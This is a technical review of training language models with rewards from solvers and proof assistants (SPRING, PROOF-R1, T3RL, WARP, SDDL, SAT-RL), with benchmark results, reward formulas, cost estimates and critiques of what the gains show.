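The model first translates the clues into formulas, then alternates between explaining a deduction in words and stating it as a formula, and finally gives its answer. Z3 combines the translated clues with the puzzle's general rules, such as one person to a chair, and checks that they allow exactly one solution. For law school questions, it checks instead that exactly one answer option is correct. Z3 then tests each formal step:

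- A step is **valid** if it is consistent with the clues and rules, and adding its negation to them gives `unsat`.
- A step is **tautological** if it follows from the general rules alone.
- A valid step is **novel** if it is not tautological, does not follow from the rules and the earlier accepted steps, and is not just one of the clues in another form.
- A step is **contradictory** if adding it to the clues, the rules and the earlier accepted steps gives `unsat`.

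Here is how these tests would classify a series of steps on the seating plan with the extra condition.

| Step | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is not in chair 3 | Novel | Ann sits to the left of Bob |
| Ann is in chair 1 | Novel | The clues leave no other seat for Ann |
| Ann is not in chair 2 | Valid, not novel | The previous step already implies it |
| Ann and Bob have different chairs | Tautological | This is true in every seating |
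| Bob is in chair 3 | Contradictory | The extra condition puts Bob in chair 2 |
| Bob is in chair 2 | Novel | Earlier steps still allowed chair 3 |
| Cy is in chair 3 | Valid, not novel | It is the only chair left |

The reward combines these results with the final answer:

base = 0.15 × parsed + 0.10 × format + 0.60 × accuracy

steps = 0.40 × novelty + 0.30 × consistency − 0.15 × contradiction

reward = base + (0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy) × steps

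"Parsed" records whether the output could be translated into formulas, and "consistency" records whether the steps agree with the final answer. If the translated clues contradict each other, the attempt receives only the base reward. If each component runs from 0 to 1, a perfect attempt scores 1.55. The answer still matters most, since a correct answer with contradictory clues can score up to 0.85, while a wrong answer with otherwise perfect steps scores 0.60.

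This protects against one weakness of the method, that the model writes the premises used to judge its steps. If it translates a clue wrongly, Z3 checks the steps against the wrong puzzle. The test for a single solution catches many missing clues, since leaving one out often allows several solutions. It does not catch a wrong clue that leaves exactly one solution, but the attempt then usually loses the reward for a correct answer.

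Another weakness, which is harder to fix, appears when the clues allow only one solution. Every statement about the puzzle then either follows from the clues or contradicts them, so a lucky guess that Ann is in chair 1 counts as a valid deduction even if nothing in the model's reasoning supports it. On such puzzles, SPRING checks that a step is true and new, but not that the model had a good reason for it.

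### What the step rewards added

The study tested SPRING on three benchmarks. Two, ZebraLogic and the law school questions in AR-LSAT, also appeared in *Sequent-Prover*. The third, Knights and Knaves, consists of puzzles in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the model must work out which characters are lying. The models had no solver at test time.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved by the base model, the model trained with outcome rewards only, and the model trained with SPRING. For the first two, the researchers tried one prompt in plain language and one in SPRING's alternating format, and the table shows the better result.

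| Model | ZebraLogic | AR-LSAT | Knights and Knaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.9 → 38.6 → 54.0 | 20.9 → 35.7 → 47.0 | 53.3 → 73.6 → 85.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 24.0 → 67.3 → 73.7 | 7.7 → 66.5 → 72.2 | 55.3 → 76.6 → 88.7 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 18.7 → 49.0 → 55.7 | 16.5 → 29.1 → 34.3 | 57.9 → 81.4 → 89.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 → 70.9 → 77.9 | 33.5 → 67.3 → 73.9 | 56.0 → 77.1 → 93.1 |

SPRING beat outcome-only training in all twelve comparisons, by up to 15.43 points on ZebraLogic, 11.39 on AR-LSAT and 16.00 on Knights and Knaves. Scores varied by about one point between runs, so these differences are unlikely to be noise.

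However, outcome rewards alone produced most of the improvement in eleven of the twelve cases, all but Qwen3-1.7B on ZebraLogic. Qwen3-4B-Thinking gained 59 points on AR-LSAT from outcome rewards and 6 more from SPRING. Its starting score of 7.7% is well below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so the base model must often have failed to give a usable answer. The limit of 8,192 output tokens may have cut its reasoning short. Much of what it learned was probably to finish within the limit and answer in the right form. The format of the reasoning also mattered, since outcome-only training of this model with nearly the same reward reached 29.1% with the plain prompt and 66.5% with the alternating format.

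Novelty was the essential part of the step reward. Without it, Qwen3-1.7B solved 19.3% of the zebra puzzles, compared with 36.0% for outcome-only training in the same format. It still got 59.6% of individual cells right, compared with 59.9% with the full reward, so the novelty reward seems to have helped this model complete whole puzzles without increasing the number of cells it got right. Qwen3-8B also did worse on AR-LSAT with the other step rewards alone (56.5%) than with no step rewards (67.3%). The researchers suggest that a penalty for contradictions discourages bad steps without guiding the model towards useful ones.

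The reasoning also became shorter. On the zebra puzzles it solved, Qwen3-4B-Thinking used 22 steps with the full reward and 35 without the novelty component. In failed attempts, contradictions fell from 6.8 to 0.5 per hundred steps. But these attempts averaged only nine steps, and most were on the largest puzzles, so the model may have been giving up early rather than reasoning more carefully.

The same model still did worse on larger puzzles, solving 92% of the small zebra puzzles and 20% of the largest, even though the training set included puzzles of every size. It also still made formatting errors. In the researchers' error breakdown, missing or badly formatted output was as common as wrong answers with satisfiable formulas.

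SPRING was tested on three benchmarks, each of which also supplied training problems, from 250 for ZebraLogic to 900 for AR-LSAT. The prompts described each kind of problem in detail. The results show that step rewards help on new puzzles of a familiar kind, but not whether the gains transfer to new kinds.

### Checking a step against the premises it cites

*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test that would not reward the lucky guess about Ann. In its method, PROOF-R1, each step has to name the statements it relies on, and the solver checks whether the conclusion follows from those alone. "Ann is in chair 1" would fail if the step cited only "Ann is to the left of Bob", because that statement also allows Ann to be in chair 2. Later steps may cite only the original premises and conclusions that have passed this check.

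A step scores 0 if it is malformed, 0.1 if its conclusion does not follow, 0.3 if the conclusion follows but the step names the wrong logical rule or makes no real progress, and 1 if it passes every check. The method also traces which steps the final answer depends on, and only those steps share the credit for a correct answer. On hard ProverQA problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 44.9% right with the full method, 37.9% without the solver's step checks, and 41.4% when all steps shared the credit for the answer.

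Unlike SPRING, PROOF-R1 was tested on benchmarks that supplied no training problems. Training on ProverQA raised accuracy from 80.9% to 94.9% on ProofWriter and from 88.9% to 90.9% on FOLIO. The FOLIO scores are all multiples of 1/153, which fits 51 problems with three attempts each, so the gain there is three more correct answers out of 153. Reasoning quality improved more clearly. The share of FOLIO steps that passed the solver's check rose from 64.5% to 82.6%, even though some proofs needed rules for "for all" and "there exists" that the training did not cover.

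This transfer is still between fairly similar tasks. All three benchmarks involve working out what follows from stated premises, and the method requires those premises to exist already as formulas, so it does not test whether the model can formalise a new problem. On the new benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues compared PROOF-R1 with the base model and with supervised fine-tuning, but not with outcome-only reinforcement learning, so the results cannot show how much of the transfer came from checking the steps.

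### Solver checks in place of labels

Many problems come with no answer, reference formula or formal premises. One way to train on them is to sample many attempts at each and reward the attempts that give the most common answer. This can work if the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. If a wrong answer is the most common, training makes it even more common.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk with a method called T3RL, which gives extra votes to answers that pass a check. A second language model translates each attempt into code and runs it. If the output matches the attempt's answer, the attempt gets several votes, typically five. Suppose six of ten attempts answer A and four answer B, and the check confirms one of the A attempts and three of the B attempts. A would win a simple vote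 by 6 to 4, but with five votes for each confirmed attempt, B wins by 16 to 10. B therefore becomes the stand-in label, and the attempts that gave B earn the reward.

Most of the experiments used mathematics problems and Python. The only test with a solver used Knights and Knaves puzzles with two characters. In one puzzle, A says "B is a knave" (someone who always lies), and B says "A and I are different". With true standing for a knight, who always tells the truth, the check becomes

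```
(declare-const A Bool)
(declare-const B Bool)
(assert (= A (not B)))
(assert (= B (xor A B)))
(check-sat)                 ; sat, with A false and B true
```

so A is a knave and B is a knight. On these puzzles, a model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 52.1% to 78.5% with T3RL. Training on simple majority votes lowered its accuracy to 48.6%. The solver check clearly prevented the model from reinforcing its own mistakes here, but these puzzles have only four possible answers and are very easy to formalise. If the checking model can translate a puzzle reliably, Z3 can already solve it. The training is useful because the first model can then answer without either of them.

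The mathematics experiments separate the effect of the tool from that of the second model's judgement. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems:

| Training | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 7.7% |
| Majority vote | 15.8% |
| Vote weighted by a language model's judgement | 18.3% |
| Vote weighted by a language model that runs code | 20.8% |

Running code accounts for about half of T3RL's advantage over the simple vote. The checking model was right only about 73% of the time, so unconfirmed attempts keep one vote each. Discarding them worked less well, and with a very weak checking model the labels became less stable than with a simple vote.

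T3RL trains on the same problems it is later tested on, but without their answers. Liao and colleagues also tested the models on other problem sets, including MATH-500, another set of competition problems. Training on the 30 AIME problems with a simple vote raised the model's MATH-500 score from 32.7% to 65.5%, and adding T3RL's check raised it another 2.5 points, to 68.0%. The model can hardly have learned much mathematics from 30 problems without answers, so most of the gain probably came from using abilities it already had, including finishing its solutions and presenting the answer correctly.

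### Proof assistants as a source of rewards

A proof assistant such as Lean can also compute rewards, but it mainly checks a proof that the model has written, whereas an SMT solver searches for the proof itself. Lean can therefore cover much more of mathematics, but the model has to do more of the work. When Chen and colleagues had their 7B model write Lean proofs for its reasoning steps, only 13.8% of attempts on hard problems earned the full reward. The proofs that passed often consisted of a single general-purpose command, which revealed little about the reasoning.

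Lean can also supply step rewards, because it reports which command in a proof fails first. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) scored the commands before the first error higher than those after it. With 64 attempts per problem, one model's success rate rose from 56.7% to 59.2% on competition problems but did not change on a set of university-level problems.

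The checks can take up a large part of the training time. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026), checking 1,024 proofs with 64 parallel copies of Lean took about 420 seconds, or 40% of each training step. Some correct proofs also earned no reward because the check ran out of time. When the researchers gave the timed-out checks longer, 58% of the proofs whose checks finished were valid. They then trained language models to predict whether Lean would accept a proof, with 87.8% accuracy, and used the predictions wherever Lean had not yet finished. This shortened training steps by about 31%, and the final model proved 62.2% of test problems on its first attempt, compared with 62.4% using Lean alone.

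In theorem proving, the statement is normally fixed before the model starts, so the model cannot earn a reward by proving an easier one. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) lock the statement and accept a proof of either it or its negation. Their system, EasyProver, proved 669 of 672 university competition problems using Claude Fable 5 without further training. It proved only 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 new statements about the behaviour of real programs. The researchers propose using these harder tasks as a source of rewards but have not yet trained a model on them.

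## Small budgets and larger inputs

Koh and colleagues used reinforcement learning with solver rewards to train a model with 3 billion parameters on two GPUs, so the approach does not need a large laboratory. Their method, WARP, also involves transfer to larger instances. The model sees constraints that describe a program's worst-case input at small sizes and has to write the constraint for a larger size.

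### Why larger sizes are hard to analyse

Some programs become very slow on particular inputs, and an attacker can use such an input to overload a server. Symbolic execution is one way to find these inputs in advance. It runs the program on symbols such as in0 and in1 instead of numbers. At every branch it follows both sides and records the condition for each, so each complete path has a list of conditions on the inputs. The conditions on the longest path describe the worst-case inputs.

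The version of QuickSort in Koh and colleagues' study uses the last element as the pivot and compares all the others with it. The split is as uneven as possible if none of them is larger than the pivot. With three inputs, the constraints on the longest path are therefore in0 ≤ in2 and in1 ≤ in2, and then in0 ≤ in1 when the program sorts the remaining two.

Larger inputs are difficult because of the number of paths. If each extra input adds one two-way branch, the number of paths doubles each time, so going from 3 inputs to 15 multiplies it by 2¹² = 4,096. The number grows even faster for sorting, because a correct sort has to take a different path for every order of its inputs. There are 6 orders for 3 inputs and about 1.3 trillion for 15.

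A language model cannot simply take over the whole analysis. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Symbolic Execution Output Like KLEE?* (2025) tested GPT-4o as a replacement for KLEE, a popular symbolic execution tool that performs poorly on large programs and programs with many branches. Given only the source code, GPT-4o was correct about 20% of the time.

### Continuing a pattern of constraints

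In WARP, an analysis tool finds the exact constraints for small inputs, where it is still fast, and the language model extends the pattern to larger ones. For QuickSort, the model might be given the single inequality for two inputs and the three inequalities for three inputs, all in SMT-LIB, and have to write the constraint for four.

If the model continues the pattern literally, it needs one inequality for every pair of inputs, or 6 for four inputs and 435 for thirty. But the chain in0 ≤ in1, in1 ≤ in2, …, in28 ≤ in29 has only 29 inequalities and the same solutions, so it also passes the equivalence check.

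WARP tests only whether a model can work out the rule behind a few formulas and apply it without error at a larger size. The prompt contains neither the program nor a verbal description of it, so the model does not formalise anything. The model also has no solver to call, and Z3 only compares the model's formula with the reference afterwards.

### The recipe and its cost

The training started from Qwen2.5-3B and used 17,700 examples. The constraints came from 23 small programs, an average of about 770 examples per program. Koh and colleagues wrote 20 of the programs, most of which run a slow loop if the input fits some pattern, such as a palindrome or a Fibonacci-like sequence. The model made 16 attempts at each prompt, and prompts and outputs were limited to 2,048 tokens each.

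These settings allow a rough estimate of the cost. One pass through the examples involves 17,700 × 16 ≈ 283,000 attempts, or at most 1.16 billion tokens if every prompt and output reaches the limit. Writing a token, or computing its probability, takes about 2 operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about 6. If the training writes each attempt, computes its probability under two versions of the model and then learns from it, the total is 12 operations per parameter, or

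1.16 × 10⁹ tokens × 12 × 3.1 × 10⁹ parameters ≈ 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

An A100 GPU running at 30% of its top speed would need about 130 hours for this, so two would need just under three days. At $2 per GPU-hour, one pass would cost about $260. Most prompts and outputs are shorter than the limit, which lowers the cost, but generating text often uses less than 30% of a GPU's top speed, which raises it. A pass probably costs between tens and hundreds of dollars, not including the work of writing and analysing the programs.

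### Results on 671 tests

The test set had 671 prompts based on about 20 other Java programs, including sorting algorithms, the Tower of Hanoi and Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. The target sizes ranged from 5 to 30 inputs. The table shows the percentage of correct constraints for models from the Qwen2.5 family, averaged over three runs. The distilled models learned by imitating the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model.

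| Parameters | Instruction-tuned | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Trained with WARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 9.8% | – | 41.1% |
| 7 billion | 23.2% | 17.1% | – |
| 14 billion | 46.6% | 36.1% | – |
| 32 billion | 69.9% | 50.8% | – |

Training made the 3B model about as accurate as a 12B Qwen model without that training would be, judging by the scores of the 7B and 14B models. It beat GPT-4o (35.8%) but not GPT-4.1 (44.0%). OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from April 2025, scored 88.4% without special training.

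The WARP model's 5-point lead over GPT-4o could come from a single program. If the tests are spread evenly, each program supplies about 34 of them, or 5% of the total, and a model that has worked out a program's pattern will often get most of its tests right. The WARP model's score varied by only about a point between runs, but each run used the same programs, so the small variation doesn't rule this out. The 31-point lead over the instruction-tuned 3B model is too large to come from one program.

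### How far the model extrapolates

In most tests, the target size is not far above the largest size in the prompt. Koh and colleagues measured difficulty by this gap, which was at most 5 in 333 tests, between 6 and 15 in another 333, and more than 15 in only 5. The prompts showed between 3 and 18 constraints, averaging almost 7. In a typical test, the model might see constraints for several sizes up to 14 and have to write the one for 20.

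The model had probably also seen sizes near 30 in training, since the description of the training prompt gives 30 as an example target. The test therefore mainly measures transfer to new programs. It provides some evidence about length, because more than a quarter of the test prompts and more than a tenth of the reference answers exceed the 2,048-token limits used in training. But the published scores are averages over all tests, so they do not show how well the model did on the long ones.

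None of the test programs is in the list of training programs, but some are similar to programs that are. One test program, RampUp, runs its slow part only if the inputs are positive, the same design as most of the training programs. Another counts upper-case and lower-case letters, and one of the training programs checks that every letter is lower-case. The model receives only constraints, so the similarity that matters is between the constraints. A condition on every element, or on each pair of neighbours, can arise from a sorting algorithm as easily as from an artificial check. The transfer is therefore between two sets of index patterns that overlap to an unknown degree.

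### How much of the gain is format

An answer counted as correct only if it had the right tags, was valid SMT-LIB and was equivalent to the reference. The 3B model's initial score of 9.8% could reflect failures to meet any of these requirements. Every prompt contains several correct constraints, so a model can copy the basic syntax. But the references nest one "and" inside another, so a long answer in that style needs hundreds of matching brackets, and a single missing bracket makes it invalid. Some of the improvement may therefore come from closing brackets correctly rather than from finding the pattern.

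The first thing to measure would be the share of valid formulas before and after training. Besides a model trained on the format reward alone, two further comparisons would help to separate the possible causes:

- A model trained by imitation on the same 17,700 reference constraints would show whether reinforcement learning adds anything to ordinary fine-tuning.
- The plain Qwen2.5-3B would provide a proper starting score. The 9.8% belongs to the instruction-tuned version, which does not appear to be the model that Koh and colleagues trained.

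Without these, the result shows that a cheap training run with a solver's reward can greatly improve a small model on this task, but not that the reward caused most of the improvement.

The distilled models did worse than the instruction-tuned ones at every size. Koh and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1's training did not focus on SMT-LIB, so the models distilled from it imitated the surface of its reasoning without learning anything useful for this task. No experiment in the study tests this explanation. The two groups of models differ in all of their post-training, and distilled models also write long traces, which may lead to more unfinished or badly formatted answers. Even if the explanation is correct, it does not count against imitation in general, since a 4B model in *Sequent-Prover* improved greatly by imitating a teacher that did use SMT-LIB.

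### Writing a program that writes the constraint

Koh and colleagues also describe an alternative that may work better for large inputs. The model writes a short program that takes the size and produces the constraint. For QuickSort, this would be enough:

```python
def constraint(n):                       # for n of at least 3
    parts = [f"(<= in{i} in{i+1})" for i in range(n - 1)]
    return "(assert (and " + " ".join(parts) + "))"
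```

The program has the same length whether n is 3 or 3,000, but a constraint that the model writes out itself gets longer as n grows, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the model writes each inequality correctly 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. It would complete all 435 inequalities of the literal QuickSort pattern in 65% of attempts. At 99% per inequality, it would succeed in about 1%. An answer can also be too long for the model to generate. The longest reference in the test set has 14,476 tokens, while the WARP model could generate about 8,000.

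A second advantage is that anyone can test the program before relying on it. If the analysis tool can handle sizes up to 6, a tester can show the model only sizes 1 to 4, then compare the program's output for sizes 5 and 6 with the true constraints. A constraint written directly for size 30 cannot be checked this way, because in real use there is no true constraint for that size to compare it with.

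An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *Exploring Complexity Estimation with Symbolic Execution and Large Language Models* (Skapars, Sun and colleagues, 2024), describes such a system. GPT-4 proposed a generator, and the system compared the generator's output with known constraints, including some that GPT-4 had not seen. The system sent any mismatch back to GPT-4, for up to ten rounds. The best version succeeded on 19 of 21 Java programs. Versions that used GPT-3.5, or that had a language model apply the rule instead of running code, succeeded on 9 to 16.

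Koh and colleagues mention a preliminary result of over 90% for GPT-4 with generated programs, probably from the same experiment. This cannot be compared with the 41.1%, because GPT-4 is much larger and had up to ten rounds of feedback, while the WARP model had a single attempt. A direct test would have the same small model write constraints in one condition and generators in the other. Skapars and colleagues also note that a constraint that matches the known sizes can still be wrong at other sizes. A rule that changes at size 20 would pass all the checks at smaller sizes.

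The same idea has since appeared in other areas, such as planning. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) finds that ordinary formalisations do not always remain reliable as problems grow, so it has the model write a program that generates the formalisation.

Finding slow inputs may not require constraints. *ShadowProbe* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a program that generates slow inputs directly, then times the target program on inputs of increasing size. For instance, one function in Python's own code removes "<" characters from the front of a string one at a time and copies the rest of the string each time. With n such characters, it copies about n²/2 characters in total, so the generator only has to return "<" repeated n times. The system found 162 previously unknown problems of this kind in five large software projects, and the maintainers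 have confirmed 84 of them. Timing shows that an input is slow, which is what matters to someone defending a server, but it cannot prove that the input is the worst possible.

### A simpler language for a mid-sized model

WARP changes the model to suit SMT-LIB. The opposite approach is to change the language to suit the model. Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions*, designed a small language for scheduling, SDDL, which has only seven kinds of statement. Suppose job A needs a welder for 3 minutes and then a grinder for 2, while job B needs the grinder for 4 and then the welder for 3. Without the display names that the full language requires, the program is

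```
resource("welder")
resource("grinder")
task("a1", machine="welder", duration=3)
task("a2", machine="grinder", duration=2)
task("b1", machine="grinder", duration=4)
task("b2", machine="welder", duration=3)
before("a1", "a2")
before("b1", "b2")
no_overlap("welder")
no_overlap("grinder")
penalize("makespan", weight=1)    # finish as early as possible
```

An ordinary program, the compiler, translates this into input for CP-SAT, Google's constraint solver. It adds a start time, an end time and an interval for each task, calculates an upper limit on the total time, and chooses the solver's most efficient form for each constraint. A model that writes CP-SAT code directly must do all of this itself. In this example, the best schedule takes 7 minutes, since job B alone needs that long.

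The study used 300 scheduling problems written in ordinary language. The models had one attempt at each problem, with no further training and no worked examples. A separate program checked the schedules, and the table shows the percentage that met every constraint.

| Model | Writes the schedule | Writes CP-SAT code | Writes SDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7% | 21.7% | 55.3% |
| Devstral Small 2 (24B) | 1.3% | 7.0% | 28.3% |
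| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.3% | 3.7% | 23.3% |
| Magistral Small (24B) | 1.3% | 2.7% | 15.0% |

With SDDL, Qwen3.5-27B scored nearly as high as Claude Opus 4.6 did when writing CP-SAT code (56.7%) and GPT-5.5 did when writing schedules directly (57.0%). The larger models did not have SDDL, which might have improved their scores too.

The solver also made the schedules shorter. Half of the valid schedules that Qwen3.5-27B wrote directly took at least five times as long as the best known schedule, which suggests that the model often avoided clashes by scheduling the tasks almost one after another. With SDDL, the median valid schedule was as short as the best known one.

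Most of Qwen's gain came from producing more schedules that could be checked. With CP-SAT code, 62.7% of its attempts failed to produce one because of errors, timeouts or unfinished output, compared with 16.0% with SDDL. Among the remaining attempts, the share of valid schedules rose much less, from 58% to 66%. Even if that share had stayed at 58%, valid schedules would have risen to 49% of all attempts, so about four-fifths of the improvement came from avoiding these failures. Returning error messages to the model, as in Ishay and Lee's experiments, might achieve some of the same gain without a new language, but Sharma and Sharma did not test repairs.

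The results also depended on how regular the problems were. Qwen3.5-27B with SDDL solved 96% of job-shop problems, where each job is a simple chain of steps. It solved 53% of project-scheduling problems with 10 to 30 activities and several ways to do each one, but only 17% of simpler project problems with 30 to 120 activities. In projects, each activity can have its own list of activities that must come later, and the model has to copy each of these links. Of 36 failures examined from the four models, 19 had missing or garbled links. A generator program would not solve this problem, because a loop can't produce a list of links that follows no regular pattern.

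A 27B model is small only compared with the largest systems. In pilot tests, models with fewer than about 20 billion parameters produced valid schedules less than 5% of the time, so Sharma and Sharma left them out of the main study.

### Sending easy problems straight to a solver

On the smallest devices, it can be best to avoid the language model whenever possible. *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen, 2026) describes a system built for a Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap single-board computer without a GPU. The system classifies each question, then sends arithmetic, algebra and simple logic to three exact programs and only word problems to Phi-4-mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters.

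The system sorts the questions by first replacing each word with one of 12 labels, so that "calculate 4 + 3" becomes command, number, operator, number. A small automaton for each category then reads the labels in order and accepts or rejects the sequence. The researchers learned the automata with a classic algorithm, L*, instead of writing them by hand. L* builds a candidate automaton from answers about whether particular sequences belong to the category, and revises the candidate whenever a labelled example contradicts it. The language model supplied some of these answers, and the labelled examples were 40 prompts.

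The system was right on 98.3% of attempts at 100 test questions. A version in which Phi-4-mini chose among the same exact programs scored 58.7%, and one in which it wrote Python for each question scored 72.0%. However, the system's own score depends heavily on how much the model may write:

| System | Output limit for word problems | Correct | Energy per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 30 tokens | 78.0% | 33 mWh |
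| Routing | 512 tokens | 98.3% | 141 mWh |
| Model writes Python | – | 72.0% | 95 mWh |

The longer limit raised accuracy on word problems from 12% to 93%, which accounts for the whole difference between the two routing versions. The most accurate version used more energy than writing Python did. The exact programs answered in 1 to 11 milliseconds, while a word problem took more than two minutes.

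The experiment gives little evidence that the routing had to be learned. Hand-written rules and a plain classifier also put all 100 questions in the right category, which is unsurprising because the categories came from datasets with very different layouts. The logic questions use simple sentences such as "All cats are animals", which ordinary code can parse, so formalising them requires no model or training. This kind of parser would fail on a law school puzzle or an unfamiliar timetable, and the system would again depend on its small language model.

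### When a small trained model is worth having

For WARP's own task, the case for a small trained model is weak. An untrained 32B model is far more accurate, and o4-mini is more accurate still. High volume does little to strengthen the case, because a generator covers every input size, so even an expensive model has to succeed only once per program.

The case is stronger when the device or the data rules out a larger model. At 16 bits per parameter, a 3B model takes about 6 GB of memory and a 32B model about 65 GB. A hospital that isn't allowed to send records to an outside company, or a machine without a network connection, may be limited to a model that fits on the available hardware. Even then, a parser or a simpler language is easier to test and could be cheaper.

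When every problem is different and needs its own call to a model, whether training a small model saves money depends partly on the number of problems. Suppose preparing the data and training the model costs $2,000, and each call to a large model costs 2 cents more than running the small one. The small model pays for itself after 100,000 problems, if it is accurate enough. If a newer model makes outside calls cheaper in the meantime, it takes more problems to break even.

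A small model can also be useful at lower accuracy if a check that takes little compute catches its mistakes. If the model is right 41% of the time and its errors are independent, at least one of four attempts would be right 88% of the time. For worst-case constraints, a solver could find an input that satisfies each attempt, and running the program on those inputs would show which attempt makes it slowest. But retries help much less if the model fails on the same programs every time, which is likely when the hard part is recognising the pattern.

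Training may be most useful where a good formal language exists but small models cannot yet write it. SDDL is a candidate because models under 20 billion parameters almost always fail at it, and a program could generate any number of scheduling problems with matching SDDL code. *Sequent-Prover* shows that a 4B model can learn to use a solver's language far more reliably. A 4B model trained on SDDL might therefore do well at scheduling. SDDL makes that task easier, but it cannot express a zebra puzzle or a proof.

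## Transfer to new kinds of puzzle

A specialised language such as SDDL limits which problems a model can state. General solvers accept a much wider range, so a model that has learned to use them might be able to formalise a kind of puzzle it has never practised. Sun and Meel tested this in October 2026 with SAT-RL. After a short warm-up, they trained a 9B model on yes-or-no puzzles of one design, then tested it on 36 kinds of puzzle, most of them new to it.

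### Puzzles made from formulas

The yes-or-no puzzles come from a benchmark built by Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SATBench*. They sampled SAT formulas and had a language model turn each one into a story. In one example, the unknowns are whether each of three musicians performs in each of two genres, and a formula with four clauses becomes four conditions:

- Carol performs in rock.
- Alice does not perform in jazz.
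- Either Bob does not perform in jazz, or Alice does.
- Either Carol does not perform in rock, or Bob performs in jazz.

The question is whether all four conditions can hold at once. They cannot, because Carol performs in rock, so Bob must perform in jazz. Alice must then perform in jazz too, which the second condition forbids.

To catch bad translations, a language model turned each story back into a formula, and a solver checked whether the new formula and the original were either both solvable or both unsolvable. People who reviewed 100 puzzles judged 97% of the translated conditions correct. The benchmark has 2,100 puzzles with 4 to 50 conditions each. Half the puzzles have no solution, so guessing scores 50%. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini got 89.4% right overall, but only 65.0% of the largest unsolvable puzzles.

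All these puzzles have the same form, a list of "or" conditions followed by a yes-or-no question. None has a completed grid, a sum or a sequence of moves as its answer. Sun and Meel used 1,575 of them for training and kept 525 for testing.

### The warm-up and the reward

The warm-up is supervised fine-tuning on 1,260 examples made from templates. The examples cover 16 types of problem, including Sudoku, magic squares, graph colouring and the travelling salesman problem. Each type comes in three versions: deciding whether a solution exists, finding one, and counting how many there are.

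In the reinforcement learning that follows, the prompt for each puzzle requires one of five Python packages, chosen at random. They are Z3, PySMT, PySAT, Google's OR-Tools and SymPy, a system for symbolic mathematics. The reward has four parts:

| Part | Value | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.1 | The grader can find an answer in the output |
| Answer | 1, 0 or −1 − ε | Right, "I don't know", or wrong |
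| Tool | 0.1 | The last program runs and uses the required solver |
| Equivalence | 1 | The formula in that program has the same solutions as the reference formula |

The penalty for wrong answers makes guessing slightly worse than answering "I don't know", which scores 0. A coin flip between yes and no scores ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1 − ε) = −ε/2 on average. For a question with n options, the penalty for a wrong answer would be 1/(n − 1) + ε, so a random guess would again average just below zero. The penalty deters only blind guesses, because a yes-or-no answer with a 60% chance of being right still scores about 0.2 on average.

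The equivalence reward depends only on what a formula means, so a model can earn it with careless work. In a training example that Sun and Meel print in full, the model passed only three of a puzzle's four conditions to Z3. It still earned the maximum reward of 2.2, because those three implied the fourth. The model never mentions this implication in its reasoning, so it was probably lucky.

The check is also much weaker on the half of the puzzles that have no solution. All contradictory formulas are equivalent because none of them has a solution, so a program that stated only "p and not p" would pass. On those puzzles, the equivalence reward tests little more than whether the model's formula gives the right verdict.

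The training prompt also lists what each variable stands for, such as "Clara conducts the dark-matter experiment in the field". This makes the equivalence check possible, but it also means that only the warm-up gives the model practice in choosing variables, which it must do for an unfamiliar puzzle.

### Results on the training puzzles

For comparison, Sun and Meel trained the same models with ReTool, called ordinary tool training here. The model can run code, but neither the prompt nor the reward encourages it to use solvers. It earns reward for correct formatting, a correct answer and code that runs. The table shows accuracy on the 525 test puzzles from SATBench.

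| Training | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 14.1% |
| SAT-RL's warm-up only | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| Ordinary tool training | 69.1% | 83.5% |
| SAT-RL, complete | 85.4% | 97.2% |

The trained 9B model scored 93.0%, higher than Claude Sonnet 5. The base model scored 14.1%, far below a coin flip, but this rise greatly overstates what the model learned about logic. Fewer than 20% of the base model's responses contained an answer that the grader could find. At least 70% of those answers must have been right (14.1 out of at most 20), which matches the score after the warm-up. The base model may have given readable answers mainly to easier puzzles, but most of the warm-up's 56-point gain could still come from learning where to put the answer. Format is less likely to explain the further 27 points from reinforcement learning.

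### The 12-point difference on Enigmata

*Enigmata* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) collects 36 kinds of puzzle in seven categories. Each kind has a program that generates puzzles and another that checks answers. Sun and Meel tested their 9B models on 1,901 of these puzzles, most of which require a full solution, such as a completed grid, rather than a yes or no. Unlike SAT-RL's training prompts, the prompts in both tests don't specify a required solver or list the variables.

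Part of SAT-RL's gain from 33.9% to 59.9% comes from learning to call tools, finish in time and give a readable answer. Ordinary tool training on the same SATBench puzzles also teaches these skills, and it reached 47.9%. The 12-point difference between the two trained models is therefore a better measure of what SAT-RL's solver-specific recipe adds.

Those 12 points still combine the effects of the equivalence reward, the required solvers, the list of variables in the training prompt and probably the warm-up. Sun and Meel describe ordinary tool training only by its prompt and reward, which suggests that it had no warm-up on the 16 problem types.

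The comparison also uses only one model from each method, the best of three by SATBench score, and each model attempts each puzzle once. With 1,901 puzzles, random variation in the answers alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 3 points. Differences between training runs could make chance gaps larger.

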